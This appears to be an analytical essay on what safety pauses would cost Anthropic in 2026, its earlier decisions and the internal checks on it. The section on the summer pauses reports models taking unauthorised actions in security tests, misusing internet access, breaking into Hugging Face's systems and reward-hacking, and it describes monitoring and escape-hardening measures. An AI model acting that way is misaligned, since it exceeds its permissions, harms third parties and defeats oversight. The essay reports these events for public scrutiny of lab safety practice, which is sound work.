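If Anthropic paused training for six weeks, it would keep selling its current models and lose no revenue at first, but it may waste some compute. Its compute expense in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or about $750 million a week. If it had set aside 25% of that for the delayed training run and found no other use for it, it would waste about $1.1 billion over the six weeks. It would probably find another use, since it was so short of compute that it had paid extra for short-term supplies.

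The other loss comes months later, when the new model reaches customers six weeks late. If the model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay costs about $260 million a week, or $1.6 billion in all. That brings the total to about $2.7 billion, roughly two weeks of revenue.

If Anthropic released no new models for six months, it would first lose growth, because its existing models would stay on sale. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If it rose by the same amount in each of the next two quarters without a pause, revenue over those six months would total about $50.1 billion.

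| What happens to revenue during the pause | Revenue over six months | Loss compared with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| It grows half as fast | $42.0 billion | $8.1 billion |
| It stops growing | $33.9 billion | $16.2 billion |
| It shrinks by 10% each quarter | $29.0 billion | $21.1 billion |

The third quarter gives a little evidence about which row is most likely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a difficult quarter because its models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use, though seasonal effects may have contributed. Revenue still rose by 47%, so customers evidently don't all leave as soon as a competitor has something better. But Anthropic was still releasing models that quarter, and price cuts and discounts had already reduced its revenue by about $600 million. With no new model for half a year, it might have to cut prices much further.

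The loss would continue after the pause. In the middle row, Anthropic would end the pause with quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion instead of $27.8 billion. If it closed that gap steadily over the next six months, it would lose another $10.8 billion, for a total of $27 billion.

**Withdrawing the leading model** is the only one of the three pauses that reduces current sales immediately. Suppose the leading model brings in half of Anthropic's revenue. If its users switch to an older Claude model and spend 40% less, Anthropic loses about $260 million a week. If they all leave, it loses about $650 million a week. Over three months, the loss is between $3.4 billion and $8.5 billion.

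Anthropic would already have committed to pay for the chips, so it would save little on them as sales fell, and most of the lost revenue would come out of its profits. Some customers would also rebuild their software around a rival's model and might not return when Claude became available again.

| Pause | Lost at once | Lost later | Compute and other contract payments due meanwhile | Estimated loss |
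|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without training | Perhaps some idle compute | Six weeks of extra sales from the next model | $8 billion | About $3 billion |
| Six months without a new release | Little | Growth, and then perhaps existing customers | $35 billion | $8 billion to $21 billion by the end of the pause |
| Three months without the leading model | $260 million to $650 million a week | Customers who don't come back | $17 billion | $3.4 billion to $8.5 billion by the end of the pause |

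The payments in the fourth column are not part of the loss, because Anthropic would owe them whether or not it paused. They matter because the company would have to pay them from lower sales or its reserves.

### Money to survive a long pause

Those reserves come to about $264 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since September. It had $146.6 billion that month, counting cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and at first raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After the banks bought additional shares, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had received about $91.6 billion in total from the offering, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia.

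Anthropic's contracts would cost about $70 billion in the first year and $115 billion in the second. Its other expenses, excluding the donation charges, were running at about $23 billion a year. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could therefore cover two years of costs, about $231 billion, and still have some money left.

Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would be able to afford a pause in training, and later dropped the promise. It is now rich enough to keep that promise, so it can't reasonably claim that a pause of a few months would bankrupt it.

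Anthropic could more plausibly say that a long pause would damage its future supply of compute. Some of its suppliers have to borrow money to buy chips or build data centres, and Anthropic told investors that these suppliers might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if lenders pulled back. Lenders might well pull back if they saw Anthropic's sales shrinking. Anthropic also raised its own funding in order to grow, so it may be unwilling to fall behind even if it can afford to.

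### Why the shares rose

According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei had announced the training delay. This is evidence against the idea that investors punish every safety delay. It might also make the next delay easier to propose, since managers can remind the board that the shares rose last time.

However, the rise is too big to measure what the delay was worth. Even at the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, and 7% of that is about $78 billion. The delay probably cost a few billion dollars at most, so investors must have been reacting mainly to something else. In the same essay, Amodei had called for rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. And a share that has traded for only eleven days can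 move a lot for no clear reason, especially when the public offering covered only about 8% of the company.

Investors also already knew from the prospectus that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for more than a month. If the news was about that delay, the price they paid for the shares probably reflected most of its cost. If the prospectus described an earlier one, they had at least learned that such delays happen.

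A long pause might also cost far more per week than a short one. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would still be ahead after a six-week pause, and customers would have little reason to leave. After a six-month pause, it would be three months behind. Investors who approved of a six-week pause could therefore sell their shares at the news of a six-month one, even if their views hadn't changed.

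Amodei has said the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. We would learn more from the share price after an extension, particularly if a rival had released a better model in the meantime.

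## Two earlier decisions: holding back Claude in 2022 and accepting Gulf money in 2025

Anthropic can now afford a long pause, but we can't tell from its accounts whether its leaders would choose one. People who argue about this often cite two earlier decisions. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared but did not release it. In 2025 Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, although this would enrich people he called dictators. The scaling policy governed neither decision, because it didn't exist in 2022 and it deals with dangerous models, not investors.

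### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, reports that the team was in awe of the model and that Amodei knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune. But he was so worried about the consequences that he decided to continue safety testing inside the company. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a similar product.

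Amodei has since given two reasons for holding Claude back in 2022. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe it was, and that the company also wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. In a later podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he spoke mainly about the race. He described a "one-time overhang", apparently meaning that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models had become while the public could not. The first company to release such a model would end that situation for all of them.

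He gave these accounts years later, when the story already helped Anthropic's reputation, so they may make his motives look better than they were. Still, he told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV, and Amodei says the delay was roughly six months. If the model was ready at the end of August 2022, about half the delay came after ChatGPT's launch. Fear of starting a race can explain only the first half, because Amodei says Anthropic felt free to release its model once someone else had released one.

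### Other explanations for the delay

A shortage of money or computing power might explain part of the delay. Anthropic had raised $580 million by April 2022, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article hosted by PrivacyTools. If each conversation with Claude cost the company two cents (an invented figure), a million conversations a day would cost $7.3 million a year, which Anthropic could easily pay. But 100 million a day would cost $730 million a year, more than the company had ever raised. So Anthropic probably couldn't have run a popular free service worldwide for long, but it could have launched on a small scale or charged for access.

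Claude may also have been unfinished. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to hurry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet it still took more than three months to release Claude, which suggests that Claude wasn't ready to sell that November. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* records that selected partners and researchers had access in late 2022 and that a wider test followed in early 2023, a sequence many companies use to launch software.

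Neither explanation rules out Amodei's. A model whose makers can't yet predict its behaviour is unfinished in an important sense, and more testing would be the right response. But the explanations affect our estimate of how much Anthropic gave up. It sacrificed a head start of nearly three months if it could have put Claude on sale in September, and a few weeks if it would have needed until November anyway.

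The benefit to the world was similarly limited. Amodei thinks the world "probably gained a few months", but ChatGPT came out about three months after Claude was ready, so the gain can't have been much longer than that. It would have been smaller if people at OpenAI had heard how good Claude was and hurried because of it.

### What waiting cost

Perrigo writes that holding back Claude in 2022 probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thinks the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

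These judgements are made with hindsight. In the summer of 2022, no chatbot had yet set off a worldwide rush of investment. If Amodei had thought an early launch had a one in twenty chance of being worth $10 billion, the expected loss from waiting would have been $500 million. That would have been a lot for a company that had raised little more in total, but far less than the loss later appeared to be. Hubinger also thought companies find it easier to give up money they have never had, as Anthropic would have been doing here.

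Holding back Claude also benefited Anthropic. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took the decision as a signal that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and this reputation presumably helped it recruit.

The damage didn't last, either. Anthropic started more than three months behind ChatGPT and caught up within about a year. By March 2024 Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public. This counts against Kaplan's argument about losing relevance. Catching up might be harder now that AI helps to build its successors, but the episode suggests that a company can recover from a delay of a few months.

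### When a rival moved first

In 2022 Anthropic held back Claude until a competitor released a comparable model. Amodei says a couple of other companies could already see how powerful the models were, and he still chose to wait. Under the current policy, the duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead doesn't apply if a rival will soon have a comparable model, released or not. That duty would not have covered the first Claude, because nobody thought it could automate AI research. But by waiting for a competitor's release, Anthropic showed more restraint without a policy than its current one would require in a similar situation.

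Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that companies no longer faced this choice. That is a sensible aim, but it suggests that he didn't plan to keep making the same sacrifice alone.

### From refusing Saudi money to seeking Gulf money

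By 2024 Anthropic needed far more money than in 2022. Amodei expected training a leading model to cost about $1 billion that year, and on that trend the next generation would cost about $10 billion. Perrigo wondered what concessions new investors might seek. If holding back Claude cost Anthropic billions in sales, it also made the company more dependent on those investors.

In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in Anthropic. The Block relayed a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that its executives had cited national security.

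This refusal cost Anthropic no funding, because the money from the sale would go to FTX's estate whoever bought the shares. It was also narrow, because Anthropic kept out one Gulf monarchy but accepted another as a shareholder. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought into FTX's stake.

In a Slack message obtained by Wired, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek money from the Gulf. Oladimeji (2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025 in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he named the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without that money, staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder".

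His other reason was that Anthropic's competitors were already there. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang accompanied President Trump on a tour of the region in May, but nobody from Anthropic did, Kurko notes. An Emirati state-owned investor was also backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by tying themselves more and more closely to Gulf governments. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that the industry had collectively failed to prevent this, so Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".

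### The limits and the admitted costs

Amodei promised staff that the investments would be narrow and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage over Anthropic. The company would not build data centres in the region, and it would enforce its rules on how customers may use Claude.

These limits give Amodei a partial answer to the charge of hypocrisy. In 2024 he had written that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. A government that hosts a data centre could seize the chips or copy a model's weights, whereas a small shareholder mainly receives a share of the gains, so Anthropic could take the money without handing over control of the technology. Amodei was scornful of people who might miss this distinction, and The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) quotes him dismissing the expected criticism as a "Comms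 Headache" caused by "very stupid" commentators.

He called enriching dictators "a real downside" and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he still judged the decision right overall. He said "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei also saw how the limits might weaken. An investor who may put more money into the next funding round has some "soft power" even without a vote, because the company doesn't want to disappoint it. He feared Anthropic might struggle to get the largest investments without agreeing to some of what it had ruled out.

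The money came from both countries he had named. MGX, an AI investment fund controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family, invested in Anthropic's February and May 2026 funding rounds. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the QIA, also joined the May round. It had evidently invested before, since Zawya's headline was *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

The Intercept thinks MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. It also found internet records suggesting that MGX and G42, an Emirati AI company that helped found MGX, had set up their systems so staff could use Claude. Such use wouldn't break the promised limits, because Amodei had told staff he considered selling to the region "pure positive". But Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE uses AI surveillance extensively, as China does. He concluded that Anthropic's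 case against authoritarian AI looks more like a cynical policy position than a sincere one.

Tokson's conclusion is too strong, because someone can sincerely fear authoritarian AI and still decide that a passive investor adds little to the danger. The investors' soft power has probably declined since Anthropic's listing, because the company can now raise money by selling shares on the open market and depends less on whether a Gulf fund joins another round.

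### What the two decisions predict

Both decisions depended partly on whether Anthropic could make a difference by acting alone. In 2022 Amodei believed that Anthropic could delay a race by holding back its own model. In 2025 refusing Gulf money would have done little to keep Gulf governments out of AI, because Anthropic's rivals were already working with them. Seven months after the Gulf memo, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Version 3 of the policy is therefore less of a break with the company's earlier thinking than it seemed to people who had relied on the old promise.

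The memo is also evidence of how much embarrassment deters Amodei, since he foresaw the bad publicity and decided that it mattered much less than access to capital. Anthropic had made no public promise to refuse Gulf money, so openly breaking the RSP would probably hurt it more. Under version 3, however, embarrassment is again most of what the company would risk by continuing.

How much the two decisions should change someone's mind depends on what else could explain them. The rows below use invented figures for a person who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would make a long, expensive pause if its model were dangerous. In the first row, they think a company willing to pause was 80% likely to hold back Claude in 2022, and an unwilling one 40% likely. In the second row, they think money and an unfinished product were stronger reasons to hold it back, so they raise the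 figure for an unwilling company to 70%. In both rows, they think a willing company was 50% likely to take the Gulf money, and an unwilling one 95% likely.

| View of the 2022 delay | Chance of a long pause after considering Claude | After also considering the Gulf money |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly a choice | 67% | 51% |
| Largely explained by money or an unfinished product | 53% | 38% |

In the first row, the two decisions almost cancel out. Even in the second, this person ends up only moderately more doubtful than before.

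Both decisions are also poor tests of the RSP. No written condition required Anthropic to hold back Claude, so the company never had to choose between obeying a rule and amending it. It delayed only a public release, which is weak evidence of whether it would stop training or stop using a model internally. At the time, it had no Claude customers to lose and no public shareholders. Now it has both, and Mowshowitz thought that in its October 2026 prospectus Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

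In the podcast interview, which The Singju Post dates to 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Amodei asked people to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said that it tried "not to make too many promises" and to keep the ones it made. If we judge it by these two actions, we should expect it to accept a real loss while it thinks its restraint can still hold back a race, and to resume once a rival has gone ahead, even if its own safeguards aren't ready.

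## The delays of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic held back models or training at least five times. It had no scaling policy in 2022, but by 2026 it had one that could have required a delay, so we can check whether the policy played a part in each case.

| When | What Anthropic did | Kind of pause | How long | Reason given | Did the RSP require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Release | About two months, until a version with more safeguards went on sale | The model's hacking ability | No |
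| Late July and August | Stopped some reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Training | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorised actions in security tests | No |
| Not stated | Delayed full internal use of one model | Internal use | Not stated | Testing, monitoring and controls needed more work | Probably not |
| Autumn | Halted the general release of new frontier models | Release | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fell short of what more capable models need | Possibly in part |
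| November | Delayed pre-training of its next model | Training | At least six weeks | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | Probably not |

The table leaves out the suspension of June 2026, because the government ordered it.

### Mythos Preview and a danger the policy doesn't cover

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

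The RSP did not require this restriction, since none of its capability thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic's leaders limited the release anyway, which counts in their favour, but nothing in the policy would stop them from releasing the next such model to everyone.

The restriction was also a fairly small sacrifice. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader among companies with publicly available models. Four days earlier, Anthropic had called in a paper for the leading companies to slow down together, but it did not offer to pause alone.

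### The summer pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In one group of tests, an outside contractor's mistake had given the models internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misused internet access that testers had given it on purpose.

Anthropic then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pause lasted several weeks and covered only the higher-risk practice environments for unreleased models. Anthropic used the time to install real-time monitoring and make the environments harder for models to escape from. By 1 September most of this training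 had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

Stopping this kind of training was sensible. A model can learn to earn rewards by cheating, and both Anthropic and OpenAI thought their practice environments were part of the problem (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

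Neither of the RSP's duties to delay mentions incidents. Axios notes that Anthropic had argued there would be no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The company then accepted, through its conduct, that it could follow those rules and still have a good reason to stop.

OpenAI made similar decisions in the same months. In July it reported that a model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused internal access to the model, then restored it under closer monitoring. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller evaluations,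 and that it restricted tests of models that could run code or reach outside tools.

OpenAI's two-week pause was shorter than Anthropic's but seems to have covered more of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI also announced its pause first. Anthropic announced its own only after most of the work had restarted, so outsiders could not check on it at the time.

Anthropic's policy doesn't bind OpenAI, yet both companies stopped similar work for similar reasons, so the incidents explain the summer pauses much better than the RSP does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wrote that the companies should act "proactively" next time, before any more models escaped control.

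### Three delays in one essay

Amodei used that word for the training delay he announced on 30 November. The six weeks apply only to pre-training. The same essay described a halt to releases and a limit on internal use, which helps explain why news reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying.

The release halt has no fixed length. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found that these filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, and it delayed some launches.

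This delay comes closer than any other in 2026 to something the RSP requires. Releasing a stronger model behind filters that no longer worked well would probably break the promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse. But Amodei did not say whether the weak filters were the ones for weapons. If they were meant to stop hacking, the policy does not cover them. He also wrote of a standard "that we believe more capable models require", which sounds more like the company's current opinion than a rule it was following.

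Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while the company tested it further and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Since Anthropic thinks catastrophe is more likely to come from internal use than from customers, this limit may have done more for safety than a delayed launch.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up here. The model may have been Model 2, which Anthropic at first restricted to the better-controlled parts of the company. If so, the limit was probably modest, because staff were using the model heavily by August. The RSP would not have required a delay for Model 2 in any case, since Anthropic did not count it as highly capable.

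### A standard set shortly before the delay

StanislavKrym quotes the full paragraph in which Amodei announced the training delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pre-training from November to January. He added that the delay was not caused by an incident or a credible concern about one.

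This has the form of an if-then commitment, and it is roughly what version 1.0 of the RSP would have required if protections against theft had fallen behind.

But management set this standard shortly before applying it. In the paragraph about the delay, Amodei says that the company will wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he doesn't say how secure the weights must be or how Anthropic will measure alignment. The leaders who chose the standard will therefore also decide whether Anthropic has met it, and an outsider couldn't show that they had started too soon.

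If this was the same delay Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus, the company chose it before it had public shareholders to disappoint. That would make the decision a little less brave than it looked when Amodei announced it, though more transparent.

Anthropic also gave up some capabilities work by reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Rojas reports that they come from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). Anthropic can easily use computers freed from training one model to train another, but it loses the capabilities work a senior researcher would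 have done during three months on security.

These moves may be temporary. When Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and related work earlier in the year, each team could go back once it met certain security criteria.

Amodei also said the delay had helped Anthropic move people into security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). We can't tell from this count how many of the flaws were serious. But if even a few hundred would have helped a thief, Anthropic had a good reason to fix them before creating a more valuable set of weights.

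### Whether Appendix A required the training delay

Neither of the duties to delay in Appendix A is likely to have applied in November, even if Anthropic's next model will be highly capable, because the company probably didn't have the necessary evidence about its rivals. A safe lead would have been especially hard to show, since Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before the essay appeared.

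The appendix's rule about copying a rival's affordable safeguards doesn't require a delay, though it might have applied to some safeguards. For instance, OpenAI had built a system that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes and pauses a model if nobody resolves the alert in time, and Anthropic had built a similar one.

The delay also doesn't look like compliance with the appendix. The appendix's duties to delay end when a condition is met, but Anthropic named a month for starting again. It also postponed only one stage of one model's training and continued its other research. Amodei did not cite any rule in the paragraph about the delay, so it was probably voluntary.

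The RSP may still have had an indirect influence. People who have spent three years writing thresholds and security standards are probably more likely to consider delaying a training run until the weights are safe. But the announcement shows no evidence of that influence, and OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can reach similar decisions without the RSP.

### The two-week wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company can presumably use the model for safety research in the meantime, although the two kinds of research often overlap. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

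This period is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law, and a government agency could extend the legal period substantially. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of how much pressure Anthropic faces from investors and rivals. The gap also fits Amodei's general position that Anthropic should take small steps alone and larger ones with everyone else.

The wait matters more the faster new models arrive. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would mean its capabilities researchers had to use the previous model about 16% of the time. With a 60-day wait they would do so 67% of the time, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind. If AI became able to build its own successor in 14 days, a 14-day wait would double the time between generations to 28 days.

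Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated the effects with a more detailed model. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, they expect the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. They estimate that the six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low.

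Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two or three days contradict each other less than they seem to. Amodei is talking about the start date of one model in a close race, while Lifland is asking when AI in general will become dangerous. Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, so the model that starts training in January can use them and may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

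So the less publicized experiment might slow AI down more than the delay that made headlines, if Anthropic sticks to it. The experiment isn't in the latest confirmed version of the RSP, and Anthropic presumably decides which of its models advance the frontier. In the essay, Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as "first steps" that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic could shorten or drop the wait without amending its policy.

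### Whether the delay was real

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether the announcement might be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would spend the next weeks on their later training anyway, so the "pause" would be a normal part of its schedule.

Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought Amodei might fake a pause in the last few months before superintelligence, but not now, when he would risk Anthropic's reputation for little gain.

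Young's reply is convincing if the worry is that Amodei lied. Suppose 100 employees knew about a secret training run, and each had an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. At 0.2% each, it would be about 18%, so the argument depends on staff being fairly willing to speak up. But many Anthropic employees joined because of its safety practices, and false statements to investors can be illegal.

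The reply is much weaker against the worry that the delay was real but only a small sacrifice for Anthropic. Anthropic could have postponed pre-training and used the same chips for reinforcement learning on models it already had. Given its shortage of computing power, it may also have been glad to use them to serve customers. Nobody would have lied, so a whistleblower would have nothing to expose. Mowshowitz makes a related point about Anthropic's sacrifices in general. Sometimes the company makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes it doesn't, but at other times circumstances compel it to act in ways that are not obvious.

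The delay may also not have set Anthropic back much against its rivals. RogerDearnaley, who defended Anthropic in the same discussion, thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than six weeks would suggest. Dearnaley's better argument is that Anthropic made other sacrifices along with the delay, especially transferring researchers, which would be odd to do just to make a scheduled gap look good.

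Postponing pre-training reduces the danger of theft, which Amodei gave as a main reason for the delay, even if the chips are used for something else, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist. It does much less to slow the growth of AI's abilities, because reinforcement learning can make existing models more capable.

An embedded evaluator could settle part of this. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". In September, Amodei explained why such evaluators are needed. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him conceding that in its own reports Anthropic is "still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

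An evaluator with access to the right records could check whether a large pre-training run had begun, what the reserved chips were doing instead, and whether the reassigned researchers had really changed jobs. Planning documents from October would be especially useful because they might show whether Anthropic had intended to start in November. The evaluator would need a clear definition of pre-training, since companies usually do many smaller trial runs before the main one, and Anthropic could continue those during the delay.

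It would be harder to establish why Anthropic waited. Both weak security and a shortage of chips might appear in the planning documents, and the managers themselves might not know which one caused the delay. But Anthropic could let an evaluator publicly confirm that the run was due in November and had not started. Competitors would learn almost nothing that Amodei hadn't already told them.

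## What could hold Anthropic to a pause: staff, reputation, corporate form and law

Anthropic's managers chose each of those delays without being forced to. If they wanted to continue a training run that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required them to stop, someone else would have to make continuing expensive, impractical or illegal. Employees, customers, trustees, shareholders and governments all have some power to do so, but in 2026 it was the US government that forced Anthropic to take models offline.

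### Staff who might refuse

Some of Anthropic's staff have said they would refuse to train a model in breach of the RSP. This is a serious threat because the company can't quickly replace people who know how to run its largest training jobs. But the threat works only if enough of them refuse at the same time.

Suppose 100 people keep a training run going, the run needs at least 80 of them, and 30 would refuse to continue if they thought it was unsafe. Their refusal would leave 70 people, so the run would stop. But if 15 of those 30 had already resigned, one by one, and Anthropic had replaced them with people who wouldn't refuse, only 15 would refuse and the remaining 85 could continue the run.

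Staff also need a safe way to object before things go that far. Under the RSP, employees can report a possible breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It has to alert the board sooner only if it decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, and even then it doesn't have to tell the public.

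Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and not to hide that such agreements exist. The promise doesn't mention confidentiality, so a former researcher could call a training run reckless but might not be free to publish the test results that prove it.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, gives further protection to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that the company broke its own policy, whereas Anthropic's channel is for reports of noncompliance. Although the law protects employees who report, the training run can continue in the meantime.

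Staff pressure can also work against a pause. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode didn't test a safety pause. But it showed that employees can help defeat a company's board. Many of Anthropic's staff own shares, and they might well side with Amodei if the board ordered a long pause against his wishes.

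### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pre-training, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September. He had previously worked at OpenAI and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

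*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Giving up the shares makes his motives more credible, but he had only a short time to observe the company. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His testimony is therefore evidence about Anthropic's incentives more than about its past conduct.

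Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes a flood of messages inside the company. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and now leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

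Leaving and staying both have drawbacks as ways for staff to restrain the company. Coxon, who left, can speak freely, and Nolan reports that he addressed a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But he can no longer refuse to work on the next training run, and his replacement is probably less likely to refuse. Hubinger, who stayed, can still object from inside, but Anthropic can point to him as a well-informed critic who finds its conduct acceptable enough to work there.

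Several prominent safety researchers also broke with Anthropic in 2026, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. It is hard to tell whether any of this changed the company's behaviour. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the month Coxon resigned, and by the end of November Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models into safety and security. We would expect this if staff pressure worked, but the summer's security incidents could explain both the resignations and the company's response.

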